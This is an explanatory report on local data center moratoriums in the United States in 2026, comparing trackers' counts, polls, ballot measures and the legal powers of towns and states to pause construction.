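# Local moratoriums on data centers in the United States, September 2026

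## Data centers, the building boom and the spread of moratoriums

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. A data center moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications to build one, usually while a government writes rules. Moratoriums were rare in the United States before 2025. By September 2026, about 300 towns, cities and counties had adopted one and hundreds more were considering one, while technology companies built new data centers for artificial intelligence at a record pace.

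In September 2026, Arizona's attorney general was asking for a statewide pause on data centers. The town of Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, had to decide what a pause should cover and how long it should last. North Port, Florida, had to work out how a pause would affect projects already under review. Baltimore County, Maryland, faced the question of what to do during a pause once it had been approved.

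### What a data center is and what it needs

Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to slow or stop construction, lists the contents of a data center as servers, chips, storage and networking equipment. According to the research office of the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), data centers date back to the 1940s, and companies later kept their own machines on site, sometimes in a closet. Cloud computing changed this in the 2000s and 2010s, as businesses moved their hardware into "colocation" centers, where an outside company houses equipment for many customers.

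AI has made data centers larger and raised their electricity use even faster. Training a big AI model keeps thousands of specialized chips busy at once, and operators pack the chips close together because they constantly exchange data. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper on local pauses, puts the electricity draw of a hyperscale (very large) data center at 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times that of a typical commercial building. At that density, a hyperscale building, which may cover 250,000 square feet, would draw 50 to 100 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts).

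Sources define "hyperscale" differently. Bommarito's glossary starts at 100,000 square feet and 20 MW, though elsewhere the same paper uses the word for campuses of 100 MW or more. Deseret News also sets the threshold at 100 MW, while New York's statewide pause starts at 50 MW. A resident who hears that the county has paused "hyperscale" projects can't tell which projects are covered without knowing the threshold.

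Land is the most visible thing a developer wants from a town. In Lysander, near Syracuse, New York, a developer plans a 300 MW data center on 120 acres, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The town board responded on May 7, 2026 with a six-month pause. Bommarito lists two larger proposals in Georgia: "Project West" in Troup County, at 513 acres and nearly 600 MW, and "Project Sail" in Coweta County, at roughly 830 acres and $17 billion. Deseret News describes a much larger plan in Box Elder County, Utah, for 40,000 acres and 9,000 MW, which is far more electricity than all of Utah uses at its peak.

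Power on this scale requires a special arrangement with a utility. In Saline Township, Michigan, DTE Electric won approval for a contract to serve a single 1,383 MW project. A large data center may also need extensive backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water, according to a draft law in Memphis described in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Cooling is necessary because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove with moving air or water.

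The developer then needs permits from the town. Zoning is the local law that sets out which uses may go on which land. If it already allows data centers on a site, the project is a by-right use, and staff must approve it once it meets the written standards. If it does not, the developer needs a rezoning, a change in the uses allowed on that land, which elected officials can refuse. Many zoning codes were written before towns had to consider data centers. Bommarito points out that data centers are not quite warehouses, offices or light industry, and reports that this gap in the code is the reason governments cite most often for a pause, though only about 40 percent of the ordinances in the dataset document such a gap.

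### The building boom in numbers

Deseret News reported in May 2026 that the United States had about 3,000 operating data centers and some 700 more under construction. The number of buildings understates the growth because new data centers are much larger. The University of Utah's Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute found that average capacity per facility had more than quadrupled in a decade. Utah's 48 operating data centers draw 920 MW, and those under construction would add 2,600 MW.

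Analysts therefore tend to count gigawatts. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, forecast that US data centers would add 21 gigawatts of power demand in 2026, and that the figure would rise to 84 by 2030. In July, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie was tracking 134 gigawatts of proposed US data centers, up 68 percent from 2024 (Jaffe, 2026, *States move to adopt data center rules*). Some of these may never be built, so the Wood Mackenzie figure reflects developers' plans more than actual construction.

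Forecasters disagree about how much of this will be built. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) estimated in April that the world would add somewhat more than 100 gigawatts over five years, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figures for the US alone. It also repeated Bloomberg's claims that the largest cloud companies were putting nearly $700 billion into data centers in 2026 and that up to half of the US data centers planned for the year might be delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected the second claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and urged readers to check individual filings instead. They write for SemiAnalysis, so they were also defending their own firm's forecast, but a count based on filings is still better evidence than a headline about supply chains.

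SemiAnalysis expects the electric grid to grow too slowly for the data center building boom. It forecasts that well over half of new US data centers from 2028 on will be powered by equipment "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's own site. An application that a town receives in those years may therefore include a power plant as well as a data center.

Data centers have long clustered around cities, but two-thirds of the new ones are planned for rural communities, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026), and nearly half of planned construction is in the South. Many of the governments now receiving data center applications have never handled one before.

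### What counts as a moratorium

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary ban on development that keeps things as they are while a government studies the problem and prepares rules for it. Under this definition, a measure that lacks an end date or planning is not a moratorium, even if it is called one.

A ban has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, prohibited data centers citywide in June 2026 with more than 88 percent in favor, and only another public vote can undo it. The same month, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 4–3 to prohibit data centers in every zoning district. Both cases come from *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), an analysis for GatherGov, which sells records of local government meetings to developers and investors.

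A council that refuses a rezoning blocks one applicant on one site, and other developers can still apply. Tightening the zoning code changes the permanent rules for everyone, but it does not stop new applications. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, tightened its code by ending by-right approval, so each project now needs a special exception. Nearby Prince William County moved the same way in September 2026, according to the weekly briefing *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026). Officials can also let applications sit without formally declaring a pause. Lawyers call this a de facto moratorium, and it lacks the legal defenses of a formal one.

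People on opposite sides of the fight over data centers agree on what a pause is for. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, written for opponents of data centers, describes a time-limited pause to put fuller protections in place. The law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, which advises developers, has the same idea in its title.

How long a pause lasts after adoption varies widely. Mason, Michigan, adopted a 90-day pause and lifted it in less than five weeks, once it had written a new zoning district. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times, most recently through March 2027, for a total of about twenty months. Adhikari argues that a pause that keeps getting renewed while its study never concludes is drifting toward prohibition. That warning seems right, but an extension alone does not prove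 such a drift, because writing a code can legitimately take longer than 100 days. A national count would include Mason and DeKalb as one moratorium each, regardless of length.

### How many places have paused

No agency keeps a central register, so the number depends on who is counting. The most quoted tracker in April 2026, the hedge fund Interconnected Capital's *US Data Center Moratorium Tracker* (2026), covers bans and moratoriums by cities, counties and states. Deseret News used it to report 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* put the same 69 in its headline but gave 50 active bans in the text, plus four permanent ones, three proposals and a remainder that included expired pauses and places still exploring the idea. The total was 78, up from eight a year earlier. The figures of 69, 50 and 78 all came from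 the same tracker within a few weeks, and each was correct under some definition of what to count.

Bommarito's figure for the same month was 222, but it counts legal instruments rather than places. About 15 of them apply only to solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage, which the paper also covers. The abstract describes all 222 as enacted, but the accompanying data page, Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

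Even 148 is more than double the hedge fund's 69, and the solar and battery cases are too few to explain the difference. It more likely reflects the effort put into the search. Bommarito used AI research agents to gather some 4,400 documents from all fifty states, then checked entries against ordinances, minutes and other official records where possible. Twelve entries rest on news reports alone. Small townships that keep their records on paper still rarely show up, and about a fifth of the PDF files were paywalls or dead links. Of roughly 213 instruments with a known date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026.

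By the end of June, reports put the number of local data center bans and moratoriums at "more than 300". *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) described this as a running total of temporary and permanent measures since 2023, most of them from 2026. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* used the same figure. Because the figure is a running total, it includes moratoriums that have already ended.

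In August the National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, released a tracker for its members with a far smaller count. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* reported that at least 76 local governments had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, and that three of the bans were permanent. The same article included the best evidence that 76 was too low, a finding by Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center that almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone had approved a moratorium. The league's three permanent bans also did not include San Marcos, which had banned data centers in June. Route Fifty noted that the list was not exhaustive, and it is more useful as a set of examples for officials than as a census.

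Three groups have covered Georgia, so their counts can be compared there. Bommarito had 24 instruments in April, Georgia Tech had almost 40 approvals by August, and GatherGov had 45 jurisdictions "in a formal process" in September, a looser category that includes proposals. These numbers fit together well, and at least in Georgia, much of the apparent disagreement comes from different dates and definitions.

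GatherGov's national figure is the largest of those that count only moratoriums, and it is a vendor's figure. On September 10, 2026 the company announced that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause". Its own breakdown does not support that wording:

- 270 had adopted a moratorium
- 25 had extended one
- 120 had introduced an ordinance or held a first reading (the first of the votes a council must take)
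- 232 had asked staff or lawyers to study the matter

Fewer than half of the 632 jurisdictions had paused anything. The four groups add up to 647, perhaps because some jurisdictions belong to two of them. GatherGov left out another 172 jurisdictions that had heard requests from residents but done nothing further.

GatherGov collects agendas and minutes from more than 9,000 cities and counties, picks out discussion of moratoriums since January 2026, and uses an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to sort each place into a stage. Its count of 632 is large because pauses appear in meeting records months before they become law. Customers pay for that early warning, which gives the company a reason to lead with the 632. The better figure for comparison with other trackers is 295, which covers adopted and extended pauses. Meeting records can also miss a pause that a council adopted in 2025 and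 has not discussed since. Townships may be another gap. Bommarito's two leading states in April were Ohio, with 35 instruments, and Michigan, with 34, many of them from townships. Five months later, neither state is in GatherGov's top five, even though New Jersey ranks fifth with only 33.

Some counts include more than moratoriums. FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that maps energy and data center development, had logged nearly 700 local measures by August. Tilton, who analyzed the list, called them bans, but they include zoning updates and other protective ordinances. Local governments had enacted 84 percent of them, or a little under 590. In *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, the law firm McGuireWoods told developers in August that "more than 100" local governments had bans or restrictions, which was true but months out of date. The firm also gave an estimate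 of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, a figure that Bommarito traces to a Data Center Watch report and dates to early 2025.

Newer counts still differ. On October 7, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 places had a moratorium or ban. That count may well use a broader definition, closer to FracTracker's, so the gap between it and GatherGov's 295 does not show that 200 places acted in a month. Urbano counted eight new moratoriums in the week of September 14, and at that rate the total would have been around 325 in early October. SemiAnalysis was still using "more than 300" in mid-October.

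| Source of the count | Date (2026) | Headline figure | Adopted or in force | What the figure takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected Capital | April | 78 | 69, or 50 by another reading | City, county and state actions at any stage |
| Bommarito | April 29 | 222 | 148 | Legal instruments, a few of them on solar, wind or batteries |
| FracTracker, in Tilton | August | Nearly 700 | Just under 590 | Bans, pauses, zoning updates and other ordinances |
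| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | 76 | Most of the 76 | Attempted pauses and bans |
| GatherGov (vendor), in Adhikari | September 10 | 632 | 295 | Meeting records since January, down to staff studies |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Nearly 500 | Moratoriums and bans |

Bommarito had found four instruments in California in April. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local governments in the state had passed or proposed between June and October 22. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, found at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. Greenwood reports that voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and favored tighter controls in 46. The measures include tax and zoning questions, so not all 46 results were moratoriums.

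States have moved more slowly. New York was the first to impose a statewide pause, on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. In September, GatherGov still listed New York as the only state with a pause. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also ordered a moratorium, but *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that regulators took in the weeks after the order. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause*, from early September 2026, is tagged "Arizona".

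### How pauses spread, and how much they hold up

Local officials copy their neighbors. Englewood, Colorado, looked to Denver's one-year pause, and El Monte, California, used nearby Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template. Florida went from almost no discussion to 37 jurisdictions in a formal process within months, many of them in adjacent counties. Adhikari calls explicit references to another government's moratorium the most striking pattern in the data, but found them in 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions where the subject had come up, or under 9 percent. Officials can copy without saying so, but neighboring counties also tend to receive similar proposals at about the same time, and meeting records alone cannot separate the two causes.

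Moratoriums often follow a specific proposal. Each cluster in Bommarito's data traces back to one or more large proposals nearby. That may be changing, since Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, saw more governments acting before any developer had arrived. Most new data centers are planned for rural areas, but only a quarter of the measures in FracTracker's list are there. Tilton suggests that this is because cities have a longer history with the industry, and because rural residents have fewer local newspapers and less information about developers' plans.

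In October, SemiAnalysis checked the effect of the moratoriums project by project, and Tom's Hardware summarized the results in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centers lay in areas with a moratorium, excluding the Texas order, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationally in 2027. Most moratoriums did not apply to the project's site or permit, or did not coincide with its timeline. The audit could cover only projects already proposed, so it leaves out any that developers never filed because they expected a moratorium.

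## How opponents from both parties bring a pause to a vote

Most local campaigns for a pause had not won one by September 2026, according to GatherGov's meeting records. Opponents try to get councils to act by pressing officials who face reelection and, where the law allows, by taking the question to the ballot themselves.

### How a proposal becomes a local fight

While comparing sites and negotiating for land and power, developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid the officials to reveal who is behind a project or what it involves. Secrecy keeps sellers from raising their prices and rivals from learning the developer's plans. But residents may not hear of a data center until officials have worked on it for months, and they then object to the officials' conduct as well as to the building.

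Preliminary talks about a data center were enough to prompt opposition in Wrightstown, a village in northeast Wisconsin. After residents learned that local leaders had discussed the idea with a developer, 87 percent of voters said in an August 2026 advisory vote that they did not support data centers, according to *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026). Stephanie Justice, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that people were "tired of being cut out" and of learning about projects long after the fact. Her nonprofit campaigns for transparency about data centers, so it has an interest in reading the votes this way, but her description does fit Wrightstown.

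Early disclosure removes complaints about the process, but not complaints about the project itself. In October 2026, developers announced that they were exploring a site in Delhi Township, south of Lansing, Michigan. Within days, local officials urged them to "cease all efforts" (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*).

By then Michigan officials had reason to worry about their seats. In the August primaries, data center opponents won races for Congress, the state legislature and attorney general (Perkins, 2026, *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*). Still, about two weeks before the Delhi rebuff, township officials approved the final site plan for a Google data center near Detroit's main airport (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*). Officials have less room to refuse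 a site plan than a rezoning, so residents who want a pause do better to ask for it before the rezoning vote.

### The opposition in Tucson, Marana and Chandler

Arizona has the best-known example of bipartisan opposition. Deseret News describes resistance to data centers in heavily Democratic Tucson, neighboring conservative-leaning Marana, and Chandler, a Republican suburb of Phoenix.

The Tucson fight was over Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex on 290 acres. The city council rejected it in August 2025, but Pima County's board, a separate government, approved the land sale and the rezoning, and the project continued. Early in 2026 a local group, the No Desert Data Center Coalition, sued the county, alleging that officials had hidden the project's purpose behind phony "potential" plans for the land. Reed Spurling, a member, argued that democracy requires open meetings and public disclosure,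 and that the county had given residents neither. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said Tucson Electric Power had used a loophole to set the project's electricity rate with the developer in private. The utility's president called the attacks on the agreement false and misleading.

Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, was also pursuing a 600-acre project in Marana. The town council unanimously approved the rezoning on January 6, 2026, and the same coalition planned a referendum there. In Chandler, former Senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied unsuccessfully for a $2.5 billion data center.

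Deseret News sees this as a sign of bipartisan agreement about scarce water and rising energy costs. The evidence is how each place tends to vote, which is weaker than knowing the party of the people who objected. Still, elected officials in the three places could not dismiss the opposition as the other party's cause.

People who agree on stopping a particular project can still disagree about what would make one acceptable. Beale said it would cool its data centers with air instead of millions of gallons of water, which would use more electricity. That might satisfy residents who worry mainly about water, but it makes things worse for those who worry mainly about their power bills. Project Blue had requested 286 MW for its first phase alone.

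Republicans and Democrats also disagree about AI itself. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report on an October poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause in development. Yet only 29 percent of the same group would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Many of these voters want the technology but don't want a data center nearby. They can join a campaign for a local pause alongside people who want to slow AI as a whole, but many of them would probably not support a nationwide halt.

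Opponents in Marana also split over tactics. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a group called Arizonans for Responsible Development submitted about 2,800 signatures in February for a referendum against the rezoning. The town clerk ruled them invalid because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. The group then asked to withdraw the petitions, and the clerk refused. Another group, Marana Citizens for Ethical and Transparent Government, sued to overturn the clerk's ruling on the signatures, while a company tied to the developer, Beale, sued to force the town to accept the withdrawal.

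### What the polls asked

National polls show broad opposition to nearby data centers, but the level depends heavily on the question. In early March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten people opposed building data centers for AI in their area, and 48 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Two months earlier, POLITICO's pollster had asked about data centers within three miles of people's homes and found only 28 percent opposed. Opinion is unlikely to have moved by more than 40 points in two months, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording and answer choices, including whether the question mentioned AI and how easily people could decline to take a side.

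Repeated polls by the same firm are a better guide to change. In POLITICO's series, opposition had reached 50 percent by October, the highest since tracking began (*Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near*, 2026). Opposition rose much less steeply in Rasmussen Reports' surveys, from 52 percent in July to 57 percent in November (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

Other pollsters found majorities of about the same size. In YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), 51 percent also called new data centers bad for the country as a whole, while 20 percent called them good for it. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll found 71 percent in favor of a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

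| Poll | Date (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Washington Examiner | Early March | AI data centers in the respondent's area | About 70% opposed |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | Construction in the respondent's community | Nearly two-thirds opposed |
| POLITICO | October | A data center within three miles of home | 50% opposed, up from 28% in January |
| CNBC, in Political Wire | October | A nearby AI data center | 63% opposed, 13% in support |
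| Bowling Green, in Trapnell | October | A temporary ban on new construction | 71% of Ohioans in favor |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | Local construction | 57% opposed, up from 52% in July |

The Bowling Green question is the only one in the table about a moratorium. Someone who opposes a data center nearby might still prefer stricter rules to a halt, and a supporter of data centers might accept a six-month delay to get the rules right. A council member who cites Gallup as proof that residents want a pause is claiming more than the question measured.

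Opposition to data centers has grown in both parties, but at different rates. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had grown more negative and more polarized in six months. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026), probably about the same poll, emphasized that opposition had risen across the spectrum. CNBC's October figures fit both accounts. Among Democrats, 80 percent opposed a nearby AI data center and 4 percent supported one. Only 24 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one, though some of the other 76 percent had no firm view.

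PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago as evidence that the parties agree. The poll covered AI's effect on the environment, and people who share that concern can still disagree about what a town should do about a data center.

CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, published in June, reports that most Americans surveyed felt they did not know a lot about data centers, and that this added to their unease. People who felt better informed also tended not to favor them, so more information alone would probably not turn opponents into supporters.

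### Taking the question to the ballot

Residents who lose a council vote, or do not trust the council, can sometimes seek a public vote instead. An initiative lets citizens write a law and gather signatures to put it on the ballot. A referendum lets them petition for a vote on overturning something the council has already passed. A council can also refer a question to voters. Some ballot questions are advisory, so officials may ignore the result.

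Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb, held the nation's first anti-data-center referendum in April 2026. Residents approved the initiative by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent. The city now needs voter approval before creating a large tax incremental district, an area where growth in property tax revenue helps pay for development. The threshold is $10 million in base value or project costs. In Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, Christine Le Jeune, the founder of a local nonprofit, called the vote a precedent for other communities. The vote did not stop the $15 billion Oracle campus that prompted it, which was still under construction in November.

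Monterey Park's permanent ban, by contrast, began with the council, which voted unanimously in March to put it on the June ballot. The count was 10,321 to 1,362 in favor, according to *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, from Fox Business. Opposition had formed against a proposed 50 MW data center of about 218,000 square feet, which project documents said would bring the city about $5 million a year in taxes. The developer had already withdrawn the proposal, so the vote concerned only future projects.

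In August, voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, overturned the rezoning of farm and residential land for a data center by nearly 9 to 1, according to Meerschaert (2026), *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning*. Four months later, another developer, the company behind Google's nearby Van Buren Township project, was looking at the township, according to Allnutt (2026), *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project*. A referendum cancels one decision but does not stop new applications, which is one reason to ask for a pause as well.

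Opponents often find it harder to get a measure on the ballot than to win the vote. Wilmington, Ohio, required 1,122 signatures, equal to 35 percent of the voters in the last election for governor, and opponents filed 1,529. In Frederick County, Maryland, petitioners needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge data center zoning and turned in 21,029. A campaign in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to referendum. Where zoning already allows data centers by right, there may be no council decision to overturn.

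A petition can also leave a town with fewer rules than before. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's new data center ordinance was too weak submitted 700 signatures against it. In March, the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal the ordinance instead of sending it to voters. Mayor Russell Whipple, who supported the repeal, said a pending referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months, while a repeal allowed the council to pass another at its next meeting.

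Ohio's statewide campaign failed at the signature stage. Conserve Ohio, a grassroots group, wanted a constitutional amendment to prohibit data centers of more than 25 MW. The attorney general cleared it to start collecting signatures on March 26, which left just over three months to gather 413,487 valid ones. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reported in June that the amendment had missed the November ballot. The group is now aiming for 2027, according to The VW Independent's *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* (2026). The number of signatures it needs has since risen, because Ohio requires a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) notes that turnout in November broke the record.

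### The November 2026 measures

Ohio's opponents did much better locally. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters favored limits in 40 of the 41, according to the Ballotpedia newsletter *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

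Very few of these measures were moratoriums. Voters approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, most of them in Ohio, but only three moratoriums, all in Maine and all for six months. In Janesville, Wisconsin, 62.82 percent of voters approved a measure requiring a public vote on any plan worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors plant. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centers on one tract of land. Wilmington's voters rejected all four rezonings on their ballot.

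Nine of the 40 results were advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters said the council should not approve AI data centers, and in Chouteau Township the figure was 83 percent, according to local reports collected in Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Measures like Janesville's still allow a data center if voters approve it. Mother Jones, which Miller quotes, overlooked these measures and the advisory votes, and so overstated the results when it wrote that voters in every place but Harwood had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Two more votes are due in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, in December.

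### Data centers and the midterm results

Candidates already saw data centers as a liability. POLITICO, using figures from the tracking firm AdImpact, counted 579 ads mentioning them in the closest races for House, Senate and governor. Virtually all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them. Some Republicans tried to address the issue before it could hurt them. In August, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, endorsed a pause on construction.

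In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned the industry in August that Husted could lose the seat over the issue, and Brown won.

It is much harder to show that data centers decided that race or any other. Rasmussen Reports wrote that opposition to them had a "huge impact" on the midterms, and a nationwide poll cited by Miller found that more than half of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it would count voters who worried about losing their jobs to AI but had no view on data centers. Democrats also gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers in 33 states, by Bonatesta's count, while Republicans had gained in none by November 5. A swing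 that broad would have helped Brown whatever he said about data centers.

In POLITICO's October poll, 41 percent said they would be less likely to back a Republican candidate who supported a nearby data center, and 39 percent said the same of a Democrat with that position. This suggests that supporting a data center could hurt candidates of either party almost equally. But 46 percent did not know where their own House candidate stood, which limits how many votes the issue could have moved in those races.

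### The case against pauses and referendums

Business groups made their fullest case in Wisconsin. They argued that the Janesville measure would complicate the reuse of a polluted site that already needs a $30 million cleanup. After the vote, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said that economic development "depends on clear, predictable processes" and that companies could invest elsewhere, since almost no other American community requires a referendum on land development. The association and other business groups had sued to block Port Washington's measure. They also warned that both measures could obstruct housing and factories. That objection is fair, because neither measure applies only to data centers.

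Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the Janesville measure, replied that it makes the city's development process more accountable on one of its most important sites. The association's statement that the site has been vacant for two decades slightly supports her side, since developers faced no referendum requirement for nearly all of that time.

The objection about uncertainty applies less to a short pause than to a permanent voting requirement. A developer facing a six-month moratorium knows when it should end, while one facing a referendum must pay for a plan that voters may reject. The difference shrinks when a council keeps extending its pause, as DeKalb County, Georgia, has done. John McWilliams of the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield said in June that community pushback was slowing the market and making some developers rethink sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center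 Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026). If he is right, pushback also affects projects that developers never formally propose to a town, and SemiAnalysis's finding of three delayed projects would not include them.

Supporters of data centers also say that towns are turning away jobs, infrastructure and tax revenue. In October President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and claimed that unpopular data centers become extremely popular once there is a financial deal. An estimated $5 million a year did not win over Monterey Park's residents, which is some evidence against his claim, but that money would have gone to the city and not to households.

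Sinema made a different argument to officials in Chandler. She predicted that the federal government would eventually override local zoning, and said the city should set its own terms while it still could. The closest example Deseret News cites is a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, which passed the House in 2025 but failed in the Senate. Towns still have their zoning power, and a town that rushes an approval for fear of preemption gives up that power.

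Some officials object to a particular pause without opposing pauses in general. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide ban, which would have run until November 2027, because it had no exemption for a project already under development. The three local moratoriums that Maine voters approved in November were much shorter.

### What a full hearing room can show

A packed hearing shows that some residents care enough to give up an evening, and it can bring out facts that staff have missed. But it is a poor measure of what the whole town thinks, because people who expect noise or higher bills have a strong reason to come, while those who mildly favor the tax revenue usually stay home.

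Ballots reach more people, but those who vote may still not represent the whole town. Monterey Park has about 60,000 residents, including children and others who cannot vote, and 11,683 people voted on its ban. The margin was so wide that nonvoters would have had to hold very different views to reverse it. Opponents won 46 of 47 measures across the country in 2026, but that is weaker evidence about towns in general because many of those votes took place where opponents had already organized well enough to force one.

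A national poll can reach people who would never attend a hearing, but it has too few respondents in any one town to measure local opinion. A council could instead survey a random sample of its residents and ask separately about a temporary pause, a permanent ban and stricter rules.

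## Which governments can order a pause

A government can pause only the approvals it controls. Before a large data center opens, its developer usually needs local permission to use the land, environmental permits from the state, and a connection to the electric grid. Withholding any one of these can stop a project, but the developer can keep pursuing the others.

### What towns and counties can stop

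Towns and counties control zoning and building permits. A council normally pauses permitting by ordinance, and in some places a mayor or county executive can order permitting staff to stop taking applications. Towns and counties do not control the grid, electric rates or state permits through these powers.

Local governments get their authority from the state, and some get much less than others. After Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, the developer RCM Hill sued it in federal court for $100 million. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority, and the company argued that the county had exceeded its powers. WilmerHale reports that the commissioners unanimously rescinded the pause two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a development checklist. The developer then dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court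 ruled on whether Texas counties may adopt moratoriums.

Where counties do have zoning power, it usually covers only unincorporated land (land outside any city or town). A county's pause then doesn't apply inside city limits, so a developer can look for a site in a city or ask a city to annex one. A developer can also turn to a county when a city refuses, as with Project Blue, which Tucson rejected and Pima County approved.

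In New York, cities, towns and villages hold most of the zoning power. On June 1, 2026, St. Lawrence County passed a resolution affirming local authority over data center sites and urging every municipality in the county to consider a pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The county did not adopt a moratorium of its own.

### How state law changes local power

South Dakota's legislature considered two bills for a one-year pause on large data centers. Opponents argued that a statewide moratorium would improperly limit local governments, and the legislature instead passed SB 135. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, the law prohibits the state from limiting local authority to regulate or ban data centers. Lawmakers could still repeal it and impose a statewide pause, because one legislature generally cannot bind the next.

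Pennsylvania now requires a developer to get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods. A town can therefore block a project even if it meets every state standard.

States can also take authority away from local governments. Florida, for example, restricted new local limits on development after its 2024 hurricanes. Many states have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, and data center developers might hope for the same. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argued in September that this was unlikely, because governors who once welcomed data centers were now restricting them. Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally favors building, which makes its pessimism somewhat more credible.

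Most statewide moratorium bills would take away towns' power to approve data centers. Georgia's HB 1012 would have barred counties and cities from permitting new data centers until March 1, 2027, according to The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Approvals issued before July 1, 2026 would have remained valid.

### State moratorium bills in 2026

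Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills during the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026) that cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Sponsors came from both parties. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York passed their bills, and neither governor signed them.

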